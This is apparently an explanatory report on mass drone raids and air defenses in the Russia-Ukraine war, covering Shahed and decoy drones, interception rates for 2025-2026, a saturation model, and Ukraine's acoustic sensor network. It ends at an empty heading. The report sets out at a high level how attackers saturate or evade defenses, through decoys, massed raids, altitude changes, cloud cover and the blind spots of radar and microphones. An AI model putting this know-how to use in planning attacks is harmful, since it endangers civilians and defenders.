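# Defenses against mass drone attack, and whether they would hold against a superhuman AI

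## How drone attacks and drone defenses work

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Some drones follow a route programmed before launch, while others are steered by a pilot on the ground by radio or cable. For decades armed forces used drones mainly to watch the enemy, and sometimes to fire a missile and return. Since 2022 Russia, Ukraine and Iran have also flown drones carrying explosives into their targets, and a single night's raid on Ukraine can involve several hundred. Most of these drones cost far less than the missiles of a conventional air defense, so the defender has to stop enough of them in each raid while saving ammunition for the next.

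### The attacking drones

Mass raids rely mostly on one-way attack drones, uncrewed aircraft that usually fly a long distance before hitting their targets and exploding. The best-known family is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds and modifies under the name Geran. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reference page last updated in May 2026, describes the common model as a delta-winged aircraft about 3.5 meters long, with a 50-horsepower piston engine copied from a German design.

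Early Shaheds flew to a fixed coordinate and could not send data back. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) describes what Russia has added since. Radio modems now relay signals between drones, so an operator can watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. The heaviest warhead loads have roughly doubled, to about 100 kilograms. Jet-powered Shaheds, which different sources call Shahed-238 or Geran-3, -4 or -5, reach about 500 km/h.

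Cheap decoy drones, often without warheads, fly alongside them to draw fire and attention. Russia's usual decoy is the Gerbera, made of plywood and foam, which cruises at 120 to 150 km/h according to Army Recognition's *Russia's low-cost Gerbera kamikaze drones break Ukrainian defenses*. Estimates of its price vary. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) puts it at about $10,000. Ukrainian military intelligence, in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia trying to overload Ukraine's air defense with decoy drones*, called the Gerbera ten times cheaper than a Shahed, which would mean $2,000 to $5,000. The Ukrainian communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov found some decoys with explosive charges of up to 5 kilograms, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads*. Others scout for air defense positions.

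Near the front, the typical attack drone is much smaller. A pilot steers an FPV ("first-person view") drone through its camera, often into a single vehicle or soldier. Some FPV drones are fiber-optic, which means the pilot controls them through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind the drone, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. Reconnaissance drones carry cameras but no warhead, and find targets for artillery, missiles and other drones.

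The Shahed and Gerbera figures in the table come from the sources above. The figures for FPV and reconnaissance drones are approximate, because many different workshops build FPV drones, and reconnaissance drones range from hobby quadcopters to small airplanes.

| Kind of drone | Speed | Range | Payload | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack (Shahed-136) | about 180 km/h | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–50 kg, more in some Russian versions | $20,000–50,000 |
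| Decoy (Gerbera) | 120–150 km/h | up to 600 km, less with a warhead | none, or up to 5 kg | about $10,000 or less |
| FPV | around 100 km/h | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | several hundred dollars |
| Reconnaissance (Russia's Orlan-10) | 100–150 km/h | 100 km or more from its operator | cameras | around $100,000 |

### A defense, step by step

To stop a drone, a crew has to detect, track, and identify it, then choose a weapon, use it, and check whether it worked. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a Center for a New American Security study, notes that crews usually have a few minutes for all of this. A Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers 3 kilometers a minute, so a crew that detects it 30 kilometers away has ten minutes. If the drone is a jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h, the crew has less than four.

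Detection is often the hardest step, because most air defense radars are tuned to find fast jets at high altitude, and drones are small, slow and low. Defenders supplement radar with microphones, cameras and receivers that pick up a drone's radio link. Tracking then follows the drone precisely enough to aim at it. Identification means telling friend from foe, which is hard in Ukraine because both sides fly the same commercial models. It also means telling armed drones from decoys where possible. Cameras can recognize a drone's model well, but they see poorly through fog, rain and cloud.

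The cost of stopping a drone depends on the weapon the defender chooses. Pettyjohn and Campbell put a guided rocket at under $20,000 and a short-range air defense missile at $450,000 to $1 million. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop a drone divided by what the drone cost. Against a $35,000 Shahed, the middle of the CSIS range, the ratio is about 0.6 for one rocket and about 13 for the cheapest of those missiles. Against a $10,000 Gerbera, the same missile gives a ratio of 45. Misses raise all these ratios. The ratio also leaves out the value of the drone's target. A million-dollar missile that saves a warship is worth the money, provided the defender has another missile for the next drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that in a long war the defender would not.

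Defenders use several kinds of countermeasures. Jamming drowns out a radio or navigation signal with a stronger one. Spoofing sends false navigation signals so that a drone misjudges its position. Guns have a short range but fire a lot of cheap ammunition. In Ukraine, many of them travel with mobile fire groups, small crews on vehicles who hunt drones with machine guns, cannon or shoulder-fired missiles. Larger missiles reach much farther, and fighter aircraft can carry them to intercept a raid hundreds of kilometers from its target. An interceptor drone is a cheap drone that hits another drone in the air or explodes beside it. High-energy lasers burn one drone at a time because the beam has to stay on the same spot for a while. High-power microwave weapons can knock out the electronics of many drones at once, but only within a few kilometers. Nets, shelters, camouflage and dispersal are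 passive protection, which reduces damage without attacking the drone.

None of these defenses works against every drone, so Watling and Bronk recommend in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2024) that armies use them together. Three layers that each stop half of the drones reaching them let one in eight through. A drone that gets through is called a leaker. The one-in-eight figure holds only if drones that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next, and jamming has no effect on fiber-optic drones, for instance.

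Shooting down a drone is not always the best defense. Defenders can defeat a reconnaissance drone, for example, by keeping it from seeing anything useful. A 2026 US military handbook puts detection, denial and disruption first and treats destroying the drone as a last resort, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*.

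### What an interception rate counts

After a raid, the defender usually publishes an interception rate or the numbers needed to compute one. The rate is the share of launched or detected drones that the defender reports as shot down or suppressed. Ukraine's Air Force issues such figures every morning, and its count for the night to November 1, 2026 is typical. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) reports that Russia sent 433 drones, including decoys, and that the defenders had shot down or suppressed 371 of them, or 86 percent, by 7:30 a.m. More than 40 drones were still in the air at that point. The rate would stay at 86 percent if the defenders stopped none of these and rise to about 95 percent if they stopped 40. The Air Force also recorded strikes at 16 locations, a count of places rather than drones.

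All of this is self-reporting by a government at war, which has reasons to keep quiet about damage to military sites and to stress the size of the raid. Outside studies that agree with the official rate add little confirmation when they rely on the same government's reports. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* (2025), for example, found that Shaheds hit their targets less than 10 percent of the time, but its data came from the Ukrainian Air Force's social media posts.

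Decoys distort the overall interception rate, but readers can estimate by how much. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that December, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066 were decoys. As a hypothetical example, if a defender stopped 90 percent of all these drones, about 513 would get through. The interception rate for strike drones, which do most of the damage, would be 83 percent if all 513 were strike drones and 100 percent if all were decoys.

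The word "suppressed" also covers several outcomes. It mostly refers to jamming and spoofing, and CSIS cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim from early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralizes nearly half the Gerans on some nights. A drone shot down by guns leaves a wreck near them, but one that loses its way may come down in a field, run out of fuel, cross a border, or hit something unintended. Often the defender knows only that the track disappeared. Some drones are missing from the tally altogether. Trokhymchuk's Radio Svoboda report, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 127 strike drones, 97 shot down*, lists 97 downed and 27 hits, which leaves three of the 127 with no stated fate.

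Undetected drones inflate the published interception rate because they are left out of the total. If 100 drones attack and the defender detects 90 and shoots down 81, the published rate will be 90 percent, but the true rate is 81 percent. Impacts on the ground may later reveal the ten undetected drones, though not reliably.

Even an accurate interception rate can be a misleading guide to damage. Raising the rate from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of drones that get through. A defense that stops 90 percent of 500 drones lets through 50, as many as one that stops half of 100.

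### How many get through

A simple model connects the number of leakers to the size of the raid. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, take it from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, who wrote it for missiles attacking a single target:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attackers and D the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys the attacker it is aimed at; it cannot hit any other. Q is the chance that an attacker hits the target if it is not destroyed first. The defender divides its interceptors evenly, so each attacker faces D/A of them. Each interceptor misses with probability 1 − P, so if misses are independent, all the interceptors aimed at one attacker miss with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). Multiplying this by Q gives the chance that the attacker hits the target, and multiplying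 that by A gives the expected number of hits from the whole raid.

Suppose each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping its target (P = 0.7) and every drone that gets through hits (Q = 1). With 200 interceptors against 100 attackers, the defender can fire two at each attacker. Both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so on average 9 attackers get through. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

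| Attackers | Interceptors | Interceptors per attacker | Expected hits | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 4 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 9 | 91% |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 60 | 70% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 for half, 0 for the rest | 260 | 35% |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 18 | 91% |

(The formula assumes that D/A is a whole number. In the fourth row it is not, so the figure there adds 60 leakers from the 200 drones that face an interceptor to the 200 that face none.)

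In the first three rows, the defense stays the same while the raid doubles twice, and hits rise from almost none to 60. The number of attackers enters the formula twice because adding drones creates more chances for one to leak through and also leaves fewer interceptors for each drone, which raises every drone's chance of leaking. Saturation is the point at which more drones arrive together than the defense can engage. In the model, this happens when A exceeds D, and each extra drone after that is one more hit. A real defense usually saturates sooner than its total stock of interceptors would suggest, because D counts only the shots it can take while the raid is within reach, which excludes missiles in a warehouse and launchers whose crews are busy.

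In the last row, both sides are twice as large as in the second row. The defender again stops 91 percent of the attackers, but with 200 attackers the remaining 9 percent score 18 hits. At a fixed ratio of interceptors to attackers, hits grow in proportion to the size of the battle. To keep hits at 9 against 200 attackers, the defender would need about 543 interceptors, 2.7 times as many as in the second row, even though the number of attackers only doubled. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive scaling, though they leave open whether a dense enough swarm of defending drones could reverse it.

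Several of the model's assumptions favor the defender. The model spreads interceptors evenly across the drones, which *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) explains is the best a defender can do in one round, but this takes coordination. If 200 interceptor crews each picked one of 100 drones at random, some drones would draw four or five shots and others none, and about 25 would get through instead of 9. Decoys have a similar effect. If 100 decoys flew beside 100 Shaheds and a defender with 200 interceptors couldn't tell them apart, 30 Shaheds would get through, compared with 9 if the defender could ignore the decoys.

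Assuming that interceptors succeed or fail independently is also generous to the defense. Armstrong checked a related model of missile combat against simulations of 486 scenarios and found it less accurate when the missiles' results were correlated. Weather could easily cause such a correlation. On that same November night, Beskrestnov said, Russia was launching dozens of piston-engined Shaheds under solid cloud because interceptor crews would struggle to find them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every interceptor works on seven nights in ten and every one fails on the other three. The average P is still 0.7, but sending a second interceptor at each drone adds nothing, and an average of 30 drones get through in a raid of 100.

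The formula assumes the crew fires every interceptor at once, which understates the defense when there is time for more than one round. A crew with enough time can fire, look, and fire again only at the drones still flying, which Washburn calls shoot-look-shoot. If a crew with 200 interceptors sends one at each of 100 drones, about 30 drones survive. The crew can then fire the remaining 100 interceptors at those 30, three or four at each, and on average fewer than one drone gets through, compared with 9 if it had fired all 200 at once. Against 200 drones, the same crew gains nothing from a second look because the first round uses every interceptor. A jet-powered Shahed also reduces the advantage, because it leaves the crew under four minutes, which may be enough time for only one round.

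## Massed Shahed raids on Ukraine, 2022 to May 2026

In the model above, a defense with a fixed number of interceptors stops a smaller share of the drones as raids grow. Russia's raids on Ukraine have tested that prediction since autumn 2022, when Russia was flying Shaheds bought from Iran. By May 2026 it was launching more than 7,000 long-range drones a month, most of them propeller-driven. During 2025 the share that Ukraine reported stopping fell from 97 percent to the low 80s, broadly in line with the model. The share then rose back above 90 percent while the raids kept growing.

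### Growth of the raids

In 2022, large Russian attacks involved about 100 drones and missiles each and came roughly once a month, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. By 2025 they averaged nearly 300 and came about every eight days. *Russia's Massed Strikes*, by Jensen and Atalan, gives a higher 2025 average of nearly 370 weapons.

Building the drones in Russia made massed raids affordable. Re: Russia's *Missile-Financial Balance* (2025) cites leaked documents showing that Russia paid Iran $193,000 to $290,000 per Shahed early in the war, many times what a Russian-built one costs now. A factory in Tatarstan began production in 2023. Re: Russia counted an average of 125 launches a day in the first half of 2025, 2.4 times as many as in the previous six months.

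The table gives selected months since then. The 2025 figures are from Anokhin's tally of Ukrainian reports. The April 2026 figures are the Defense Ministry's, as given in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Launches Record Number of Drones at Ukraine in April* (2026). The May figures are from Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a newsletter that draws on a database of air strikes since 2022. All the figures include decoys as well as strike drones. "Not stopped" means only that the defenders did not report shooting down or suppressing the drone. It may still have missed its target.

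| Month | Launched | Not stopped | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 102 | 97.4% | Anokhin |
| April 2025 | 2,422 | 379 | 84.4% | Anokhin |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 723 | 88.5% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 989 | 81.3% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 886 | 82.7% | Anokhin |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 722 | 89.0% | UNITED24 Media |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 634 | 91.5% | Welsch |

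The largest raids grew too. Russia launched 728 drones on the night of July 9, 2025, a record at the time. It launched 948 in 24 hours on March 23–24, 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Launched Record 948 Drones at Ukraine in a Single Day* (2026). The Ukrainian Air Force counted 1,428 between the mornings of May 13 and May 14, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Over 1,400 Drones Against Ukraine in One Day* (2026). Whether that broke the March record depends on when the day starts. The March count ran from evening to evening. Welsch also groups each night with the following day, and gets 892 for May 13.

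President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia launched 1,567 drones over the two days of the attack, according to the Reuters report *Russia pounds Ukraine in heaviest wartime drone attack over two days* (Harmash and Kovalenko, 2026). That was well over half of the 2,500 drones that *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts for the record week of May 11 to 17.

### How Russia tried to saturate the defense

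An attacker can saturate a defense by sending most of a raid at one city, because crews guarding other cities cannot help defend it. Russia did this on July 9, 2025, when it sent most of its 728 drones and 13 missiles toward Kyiv.

CSIS describes attacks in which Russia mixed drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles so that Ukrainian commanders had to divide their interceptors among them. The drones flew on overlapping paths and at staggered times. Anokhin thinks the drones' main purpose in these raids was to exhaust the defense so that more of the expensive missiles would get through.

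Russia also flew its Shaheds higher. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training center for drone pilots, said in 2025 that they could climb to 5 kilometers, beyond the reach of machine guns and some shoulder-fired missiles. They then dived steeply at their targets, which left defenders little time to shoot them down, especially at night.

Decoys gave crews more tracks to deal with. Forbes Ukraine estimated in May 2025 that decoys made up about half of Russian production. Anokhin's figures imply about 40 percent of launches in the last quarter of that year, and the analyst Clément Molin put the share at 30 to 40 percent in spring 2026, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026). Even at 30 percent, the May 2026 launches would have included about 2,250 decoys.

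In March 2026 Russia began spreading its largest attacks across the country and over most of a day. In that month's record raid, it launched 392 drones overnight and another 556 in daylight. Re: Russia's *A War of Attrition in The Skies* cites the Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko, who believes Russia had held back launches for about ten days to stockpile drones for the raid. Beskrestnov thought Russia was using the long attacks to find weak points in the defense.

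Russia may also have had no choice but to spread the raid out. Kovalenko estimated that its launch sites could together send up to 1,000 drones in a coordinated launch, but in March they needed almost a full day to send 948. That is an average of 40 an hour over a very large country. However, drones do bunch together, and Welsch reports that as many as 50 may arrive within 30 seconds during heavy attacks over the Black Sea. A coastal crew could easily be saturated even when the national defense was not.

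### Why the rate fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026

Analysts give several reasons for the fall. CSIS emphasizes the new flight patterns and higher altitudes. Anokhin adds antennas that resist jamming, and cameras and radio links that let operators steer around defenses. He also notes that many raids hit regions near the front or the Russian border, where short flights gave crews less time. He gives the most weight to the constant large numbers of drones, which used up the defenders' ammunition. Re: Russia likewise reports that crews were running short of guided rockets and increasingly relied on helicopters and jets, at a much higher cost.

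The number of drones launched does not by itself explain the monthly interception rates. Launches dropped from 4,198 in March 2025 to 2,422 in April, yet the interception rate fell from 91 to 84 percent. In July, launches reached their peak for the year, and the rate was back up to 88.5 percent. An ammunition shortage after the heavy March raids could explain April's lower rate, but not July's recovery unless new supplies had arrived. Changes in the drones and their routes seem a likelier cause of the April drop, though monthly totals are not detailed enough to separate the possible causes.

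The usual source for the recovery in interception rates is a series from Ukraine's Defense Ministry. *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports the ministry's rates as 80.2 percent in December 2025, 85.6 percent in February 2026 and 89.9 percent in March. These rates probably include missiles, because the ministry counted 6,600 attacks in March, while the AFP count in The Moscow Times' *Russia Fired Record Number of Drones at Ukraine in April* (2026) implies about 6,450 drones. For drones alone, Anokhin's December rate was 82.7 percent, and Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XV* gives 90 percent for March. The improvement against drones was therefore closer to seven points than ten.

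Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the ministry credited new air defense systems and further development of proven ones. Welsch points to better coordination and analysis within the air defense, and to more interceptor drones.

The timing supports interceptor drones as the explanation. Ukraine used them in combat in 2025 but scaled them up in 2026, and Harasym and colleagues cite Ukrainian figures showing that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March. Ukraine's commander in chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said interceptors destroyed more than 70 percent of the Shahed-type drones downed around Kyiv in February. Private companies also began forming air defense groups under military command, but these had shot down only a handful of drones by the end of March.

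The share of decoys seems to have been steady or falling, so it cannot explain the recovery. Clearer skies may have helped, but the season cannot be the main reason because the rate had collapsed in the spring of 2025.

### The heaviest nights

The interception rate in the raids below was higher than the average for the month. If Russia had saturated the defense as a whole, the rate should have been lowest in the largest raids.

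| Raid | Drones | Share stopped | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5–6, 2025 | 653 | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| December 22–23, 2025 | 635 | 93.9% | 82.7% |
| December 26–27, 2025 | 519 | 95.2% | 82.7% |
| March 23–24, 2026 | 948 | 95.6% | 90% |
| April 1, 2026 | 700 | nearly 92% | 89.0% |
| May 13–14, 2026 | 1,428 | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| May 17–18, 2026 | 524 | 96.0% | 91.5% |

The December figures are Anokhin's, and the last row uses Air Force numbers from the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 18, 2026* (2026). In the three December raids combined, 6.9 percent of the drones got past the defense, compared with 22.9 percent on the other days of that month.

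Large raids often contain more decoys, which might make the defense look better than it was. If every drone that got through in December was a strike drone, then 12 percent of the about 1,000 strike drones Russia sent in the three large raids got through, compared with 37 percent in the rest of the month. These are upper limits. If decoys were just as likely as strike drones to get through, both figures would be lower, but the gap would remain.

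Geography better explains why large raids got a smaller share of their drones through. Anokhin found that raids of 100 to 200 drones sometimes got 40 to 50 percent of them through, and he connects high success with targets near the border. Large raids flew deeper into Ukraine, past more defense crews. The comparison therefore does not prove that adding drones to a raid helps the defender, but it does show that Russia had not overwhelmed the national defense with as many as 1,428 drones in a day.

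Russia still got more drones through by launching more. In the 24 hours to the morning of May 14, Ukraine failed to stop 66 drones, compared with an average of about 20 a day over the month. Russia had to launch almost six times its usual number to get that many through.

The drones might also have helped the missiles flying with them get through. On May 13–14 Ukraine intercepted 41 of 56 missiles. At Welsch's average interception rates for May (78 percent for cruise missiles and 26 percent for ballistic missiles), it would have intercepted about 33, so the huge drone raid did not visibly help the missiles. Four nights later Ukraine intercepted only four of 22 missiles, compared with about ten at the same average rates. But the second raid used a different type of cruise missile, and two nights are too few to show whether the drones helped.

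### What got through

In February 2025 Ukraine stopped 97.4 percent of 3,904 drones, and 102 got through. In May 2026 it stopped 91.5 percent of 7,503, and 634 got through. The share stopped fell by only six points, but six times as many drones got through, because Russia launched almost twice as many and the share that got through more than tripled.

May was still a clear improvement on October 2025, for which Welsch counts 1,077 leakers, somewhat more than Anokhin does. The number of locations hit fell further, from 979 to 458. Welsch concludes that Russian drones had become less accurate, though the count would also fall if more drones hit the same place. Ukraine's Defense Ministry aims to intercept 95 percent of drones, which would leave about 375 leakers a month at May's launch volume.

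Although fewer drones got through, Welsch estimates that the total explosive payload getting past the defense rose from 44 tonnes in April to 60 in May, because Russia fired more missiles, whose warheads weigh 400 to 500 kilograms. Civilian casualties in May were the highest for any month in four years, with at least 274 people killed and 1,763 injured, according to the United Nations count he cites. Drones caused only some of these casualties. In the attack of May 13–14, a cruise missile killed 24 people in one Kyiv apartment building, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

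According to Anokhin, Russia aimed four combined raids in December 2025 mainly at energy facilities. Re: Russia writes that the winter's strikes brought Ukraine to the brink of a humanitarian catastrophe, and describes missiles as the main striking force. At the peak of the energy campaign in autumn 2025, Russia was firing about 7.5 missiles a day, more than half of them ballistic.

Drones contributed to the grid damage by hitting targets and by drawing fire, but their share of it is unclear. The damage also depends on where weapons land. Odesa's region gets its electricity through a few main transmission lines, so Welsch warns that a handful of hits there can disrupt the ports and much of Ukraine's export trade.

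### How far to trust the figures

Most outside counts only add up the Ukrainian military's daily reports, so they do little to confirm those reports. AFP's count does this, as does the May count by the Ukrainian project Oko Hora, which The Insider cites.

Sources differ even on the monthly totals. For April 2026, AFP and the Defense Ministry give 6,583 drones, while *Russia sets new record for drone, missile attacks on Ukraine in April* (Brennan, 2026) gives ABC News' total of 6,663 and a slightly lower interception rate. For May, Oko Hora counts at least 8,150 drones, about 650 more than Welsch, but it also counts nearly 7,500 shot down, so roughly the same number got through in both counts.

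Ukrainian officials do not always agree with one another either. The Defense Ministry reported a combined interception rate of 90.75 percent for drones and missiles in May, according to UNN's *Air defense intercepted over 7,500 targets in a month* (2026). The General Staff reported just over 88 percent, according to ABC Color's *Ukrainian effectiveness in intercepting missiles and drones exceeded 88%* (2026).

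Reports of damage on the ground offer a more independent check. Welsch's monitor, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), had recorded about 17,300 such reports since 2022 by its April 2026 issue. Its database passed 100,000 air strikes, including intercepted ones, in early May. That is about 17 damage reports per 100 weapons. This ratio differs from the hit rate because falling debris also causes damage, one weapon can produce several reports, and Ukraine keeps many hits on military sites secret. But if the defenders had been stopping only half of the drones, there would probably be far more reports.

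The Air Force has also published many unflattering numbers. By its own reports, 66 percent of the drones launched on August 9, 2025 got through, and its monthly interception rate was poor for most of that year. Ukraine had some reason to publicize bad results while it was asking allies for weapons, so publishing them is only modest evidence of honesty.

Counting differences of two or three percentage points are too small to explain the fall and recovery of the interception rate. The number of drones that got through is much less certain, because when the rate is high, a small error in it changes that number by a large proportion. If the true rate for May was 89 percent instead of 91.5, about 825 drones got through, not 634.

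## Finding small, low-flying drones

The farther away a crew detects a drone, the more minutes they have to stop it. Radar is still the main sensor, but it often misses small, low-flying drones, so Ukraine has supplemented it with thousands of cheap microphones.

### Why radar misses low drones

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything below the radar's horizon. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect a drone is therefore about

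d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the drone in meters. (The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, increased by a third because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downward.) For a radar at 10 meters and a drone at 50 meters, d is 4.12 × (3.16 + 7.07), or about 42 kilometers.

| Radar height | Drone height | Horizon | Warning at 180 km/h | Warning at 600 km/h |
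|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50 m | 42 km | 14 min | 4 min |
| 30 m | 50 m | 52 km | 17 min | 5 min |
| 10 m | 300 m | 84 km | 28 min | 8 min |
| 10 m | 2,000 m | 197 km | 66 min | 20 min |
| 6,000 m | 50 m | 348 km | 116 min | 35 min |

These are upper limits, because hills, buildings and trees often block the beam sooner. A taller mast adds only a little range, but putting the radar on an aircraft adds much more. In late November 2026 Ukraine's Air Force showed its Swedish Saab 340 radar aircraft for the first time. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives its range as 300 to 400 kilometers when flying at 6,000 meters, which fits the last row. Such aircraft are scarce, and flying one near the front exposes it to enemy fire.

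A drone above the horizon may still return an echo too weak to detect. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way to the drone and the echo spreads out again on the way back. If a drone reflects one ten-thousandth as much as a large airplane, the same radar will detect it at only a tenth of the distance. The weak echo often limits detection more than the horizon does. Some smaller radars in Ukraine have a tracking range of only 10 to 35 kilometers, depending on the target.

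The ground also reflects radar pulses, and a low drone's echo can disappear among these reflections, which engineers call clutter. Radars remove clutter by filtering out whatever is still or slow. But a small quadcopter can be about as big and as slow as a bird, so a filter strict enough to remove birds also removes the drone. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) lists birds as a common cause of false alarms and reports that adding a microphone to the radar improved detection in outdoor tests.

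A radar's pulses also reveal its location. Russian forces quickly destroyed many Ukrainian radars in 2022, and Iran struck radars in the Gulf in 2026.

### Sensors that can find a silent drone

A drone's radio link to its operator is often the easiest thing to detect. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on drone surveillance, notes that the link also reveals a lot about the drone's mission. But a fiber-optic drone transmits no radio signal, and a Shahed on a programmed route may not either. The modems Russia has added to some Shaheds should make those drones easier to find, at least while transmitting.

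The table draws partly on *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on acoustic detection that compares it with the other methods.

| Sensor | Works if the drone emits no radio signal? | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Yes | Long range; measures distance; works in the dark | Horizon, weak echoes, clutter, birds; reveals its own position |
| Passive radio receiver | No | Long range; can often identify the model | Useless against autonomous and fiber-optic drones |
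| Ordinary camera | Yes | Shows what the object is | Needs light, clear air and a line of sight |
| Thermal camera | Yes | Works at night | Needs a line of sight; fog and cloud block it |
| Microphone | Yes | Cheap; reveals nothing about its own position | Range of a few kilometers at most; wind and noise |

Cameras with enough zoom to identify a distant drone cover only a small patch of sky, so the operator usually needs another sensor to know where to point them.

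### How Ukraine's microphones track a drone

The piston engine of a Shahed sounds like a lawnmower, and people can hear it from far away. Ukrainian engineers began using this sound to detect the drones in 2022 and built two listening networks. Sky Fortress covers the country, while Zvook covers about 5 percent of it, mostly near the Russian border. The US Army journal article *Mobility Matters* (Davis 2024) describes them as one project that changed its name, but UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* says they now operate separately.

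Each early Sky Fortress station was a flat box about 30 centimeters square containing an Android phone and a backup battery. A dish about the size of a satellite TV dish focused sound onto the microphone. Engineers mounted the stations on cell towers and poles. Software trained on labeled recordings detects whether a sound comes from a drone or missile. It can use the steady tone that a propeller makes. The tone's frequency is the number of blades times the number of turns per second, so a two-bladed propeller turning 100 times a second produces a 200-hertz tone, with overtones at multiples of that.

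A station with a single microphone can report only that a drone is within earshot, so a central computer works out the drone's route from the order in which stations report it. If 14,000 stations were spread evenly over the roughly 500,000 square kilometers that Ukraine controls, they would be about six kilometers apart, and a Shahed would pass one about every two minutes.

Other systems put several microphones at each station. The sound reaches them at slightly different times, which gives its direction, and the directions from two stations cross at the drone's position. In 2024 Zvook was developing a four-microphone station that would be accurate to about 5 degrees, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At three kilometers, a 5-degree error misplaces the drone by about 260 meters, which is accurate enough to tell a crew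 where to look but not to aim a gun. In *Acoustic detection network technology is reborn*, an article in China's military newspaper, Zhang (2026) considers multi-microphone stations better suited to guarding a single important site, and the cheaper stations better suited to covering wide areas.

Mobile fire groups receive the tracks, combined with radar data, on tablets. Davis describes operators sending several groups to the area the drone is expected to cross, where they wait with machine guns and searchlights. Zvook's detections usually appear in the army's Delta software within 12 seconds, with a nine-second recording so someone can check the sound.

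### What the network costs and how well it works

According to The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones*, General James Hecker, then the commander of US air forces in Europe, first put Ukraine's microphone network at 6,000 sensors. By July 2024 he put it at 9,500. In mid-2025, UNITED24 Media reported 14,000 sensors, at $400 to $1,000 each, and NATO funding for another 15,000 to fill gaps and replace old units. Kaszeta (2026), in *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, still gives 14,000 to 15,000, so either many of the new sensors replaced old ones or the public figures are out of date.

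At those prices, 14,000 sensors cost between $5.6 million and $14 million. NATO official Tom Goffus gave a total of $54 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *“It's crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*, which may include installation, software and communications. Covering the same area with radar would cost far more. Online.UA's *Ukraine has adopted a new strategy to protect the sky from attacks* says a radar that can detect a small drone at 5 kilometers can cost $500,000. For $54 million, Ukraine could buy 108 such radars, which would cover less than 2 percent of the territory it controls.

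The best-known result comes from Hecker, who said the network helped Ukraine shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack in spring 2024. This 95 percent rate measures the whole defense on one night that an admirer of the system chose. Ukraine also had the microphones throughout 2025, when its interception rate fell to the low 80s. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance mission for Ukraine, repeats Hecker's figure but relies on press reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

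UNITED24 Media reported a more useful figure in mid-2025, that Ukraine tracked 20 percent of targets by sound alone. If this is right, those targets would have gone untracked without the microphones. However, the figure seems to come from the network's own engineers, and nobody outside Ukraine has checked it.

Claims about the software's accuracy vary. Davis reports that it produced no false alarms, which is hard to believe of thousands of outdoor microphones. Zvook's manager gave a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent. This is presumably the share of alerts that were false, because if the software misjudged 1.6 percent of all nine-second clips, each station would raise about six false alarms an hour. Davis also writes that when Russia altered its drones' sound, accuracy fell by only 3 percent, and the developers restored it by retraining the software on the new sound.

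Accuracy figures from research papers need similar caution. *EchoHawk* warns about training and testing software on clips from the same recording session. The software can then score well by recognizing that session's background noise instead of the drone.

Some gun crews rate the warnings less highly than the generals do. In Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds*, the commander of a mobile fire group said that warnings very often arrive when his crew can already hear the drone.

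### Wind, altitude and silent drones

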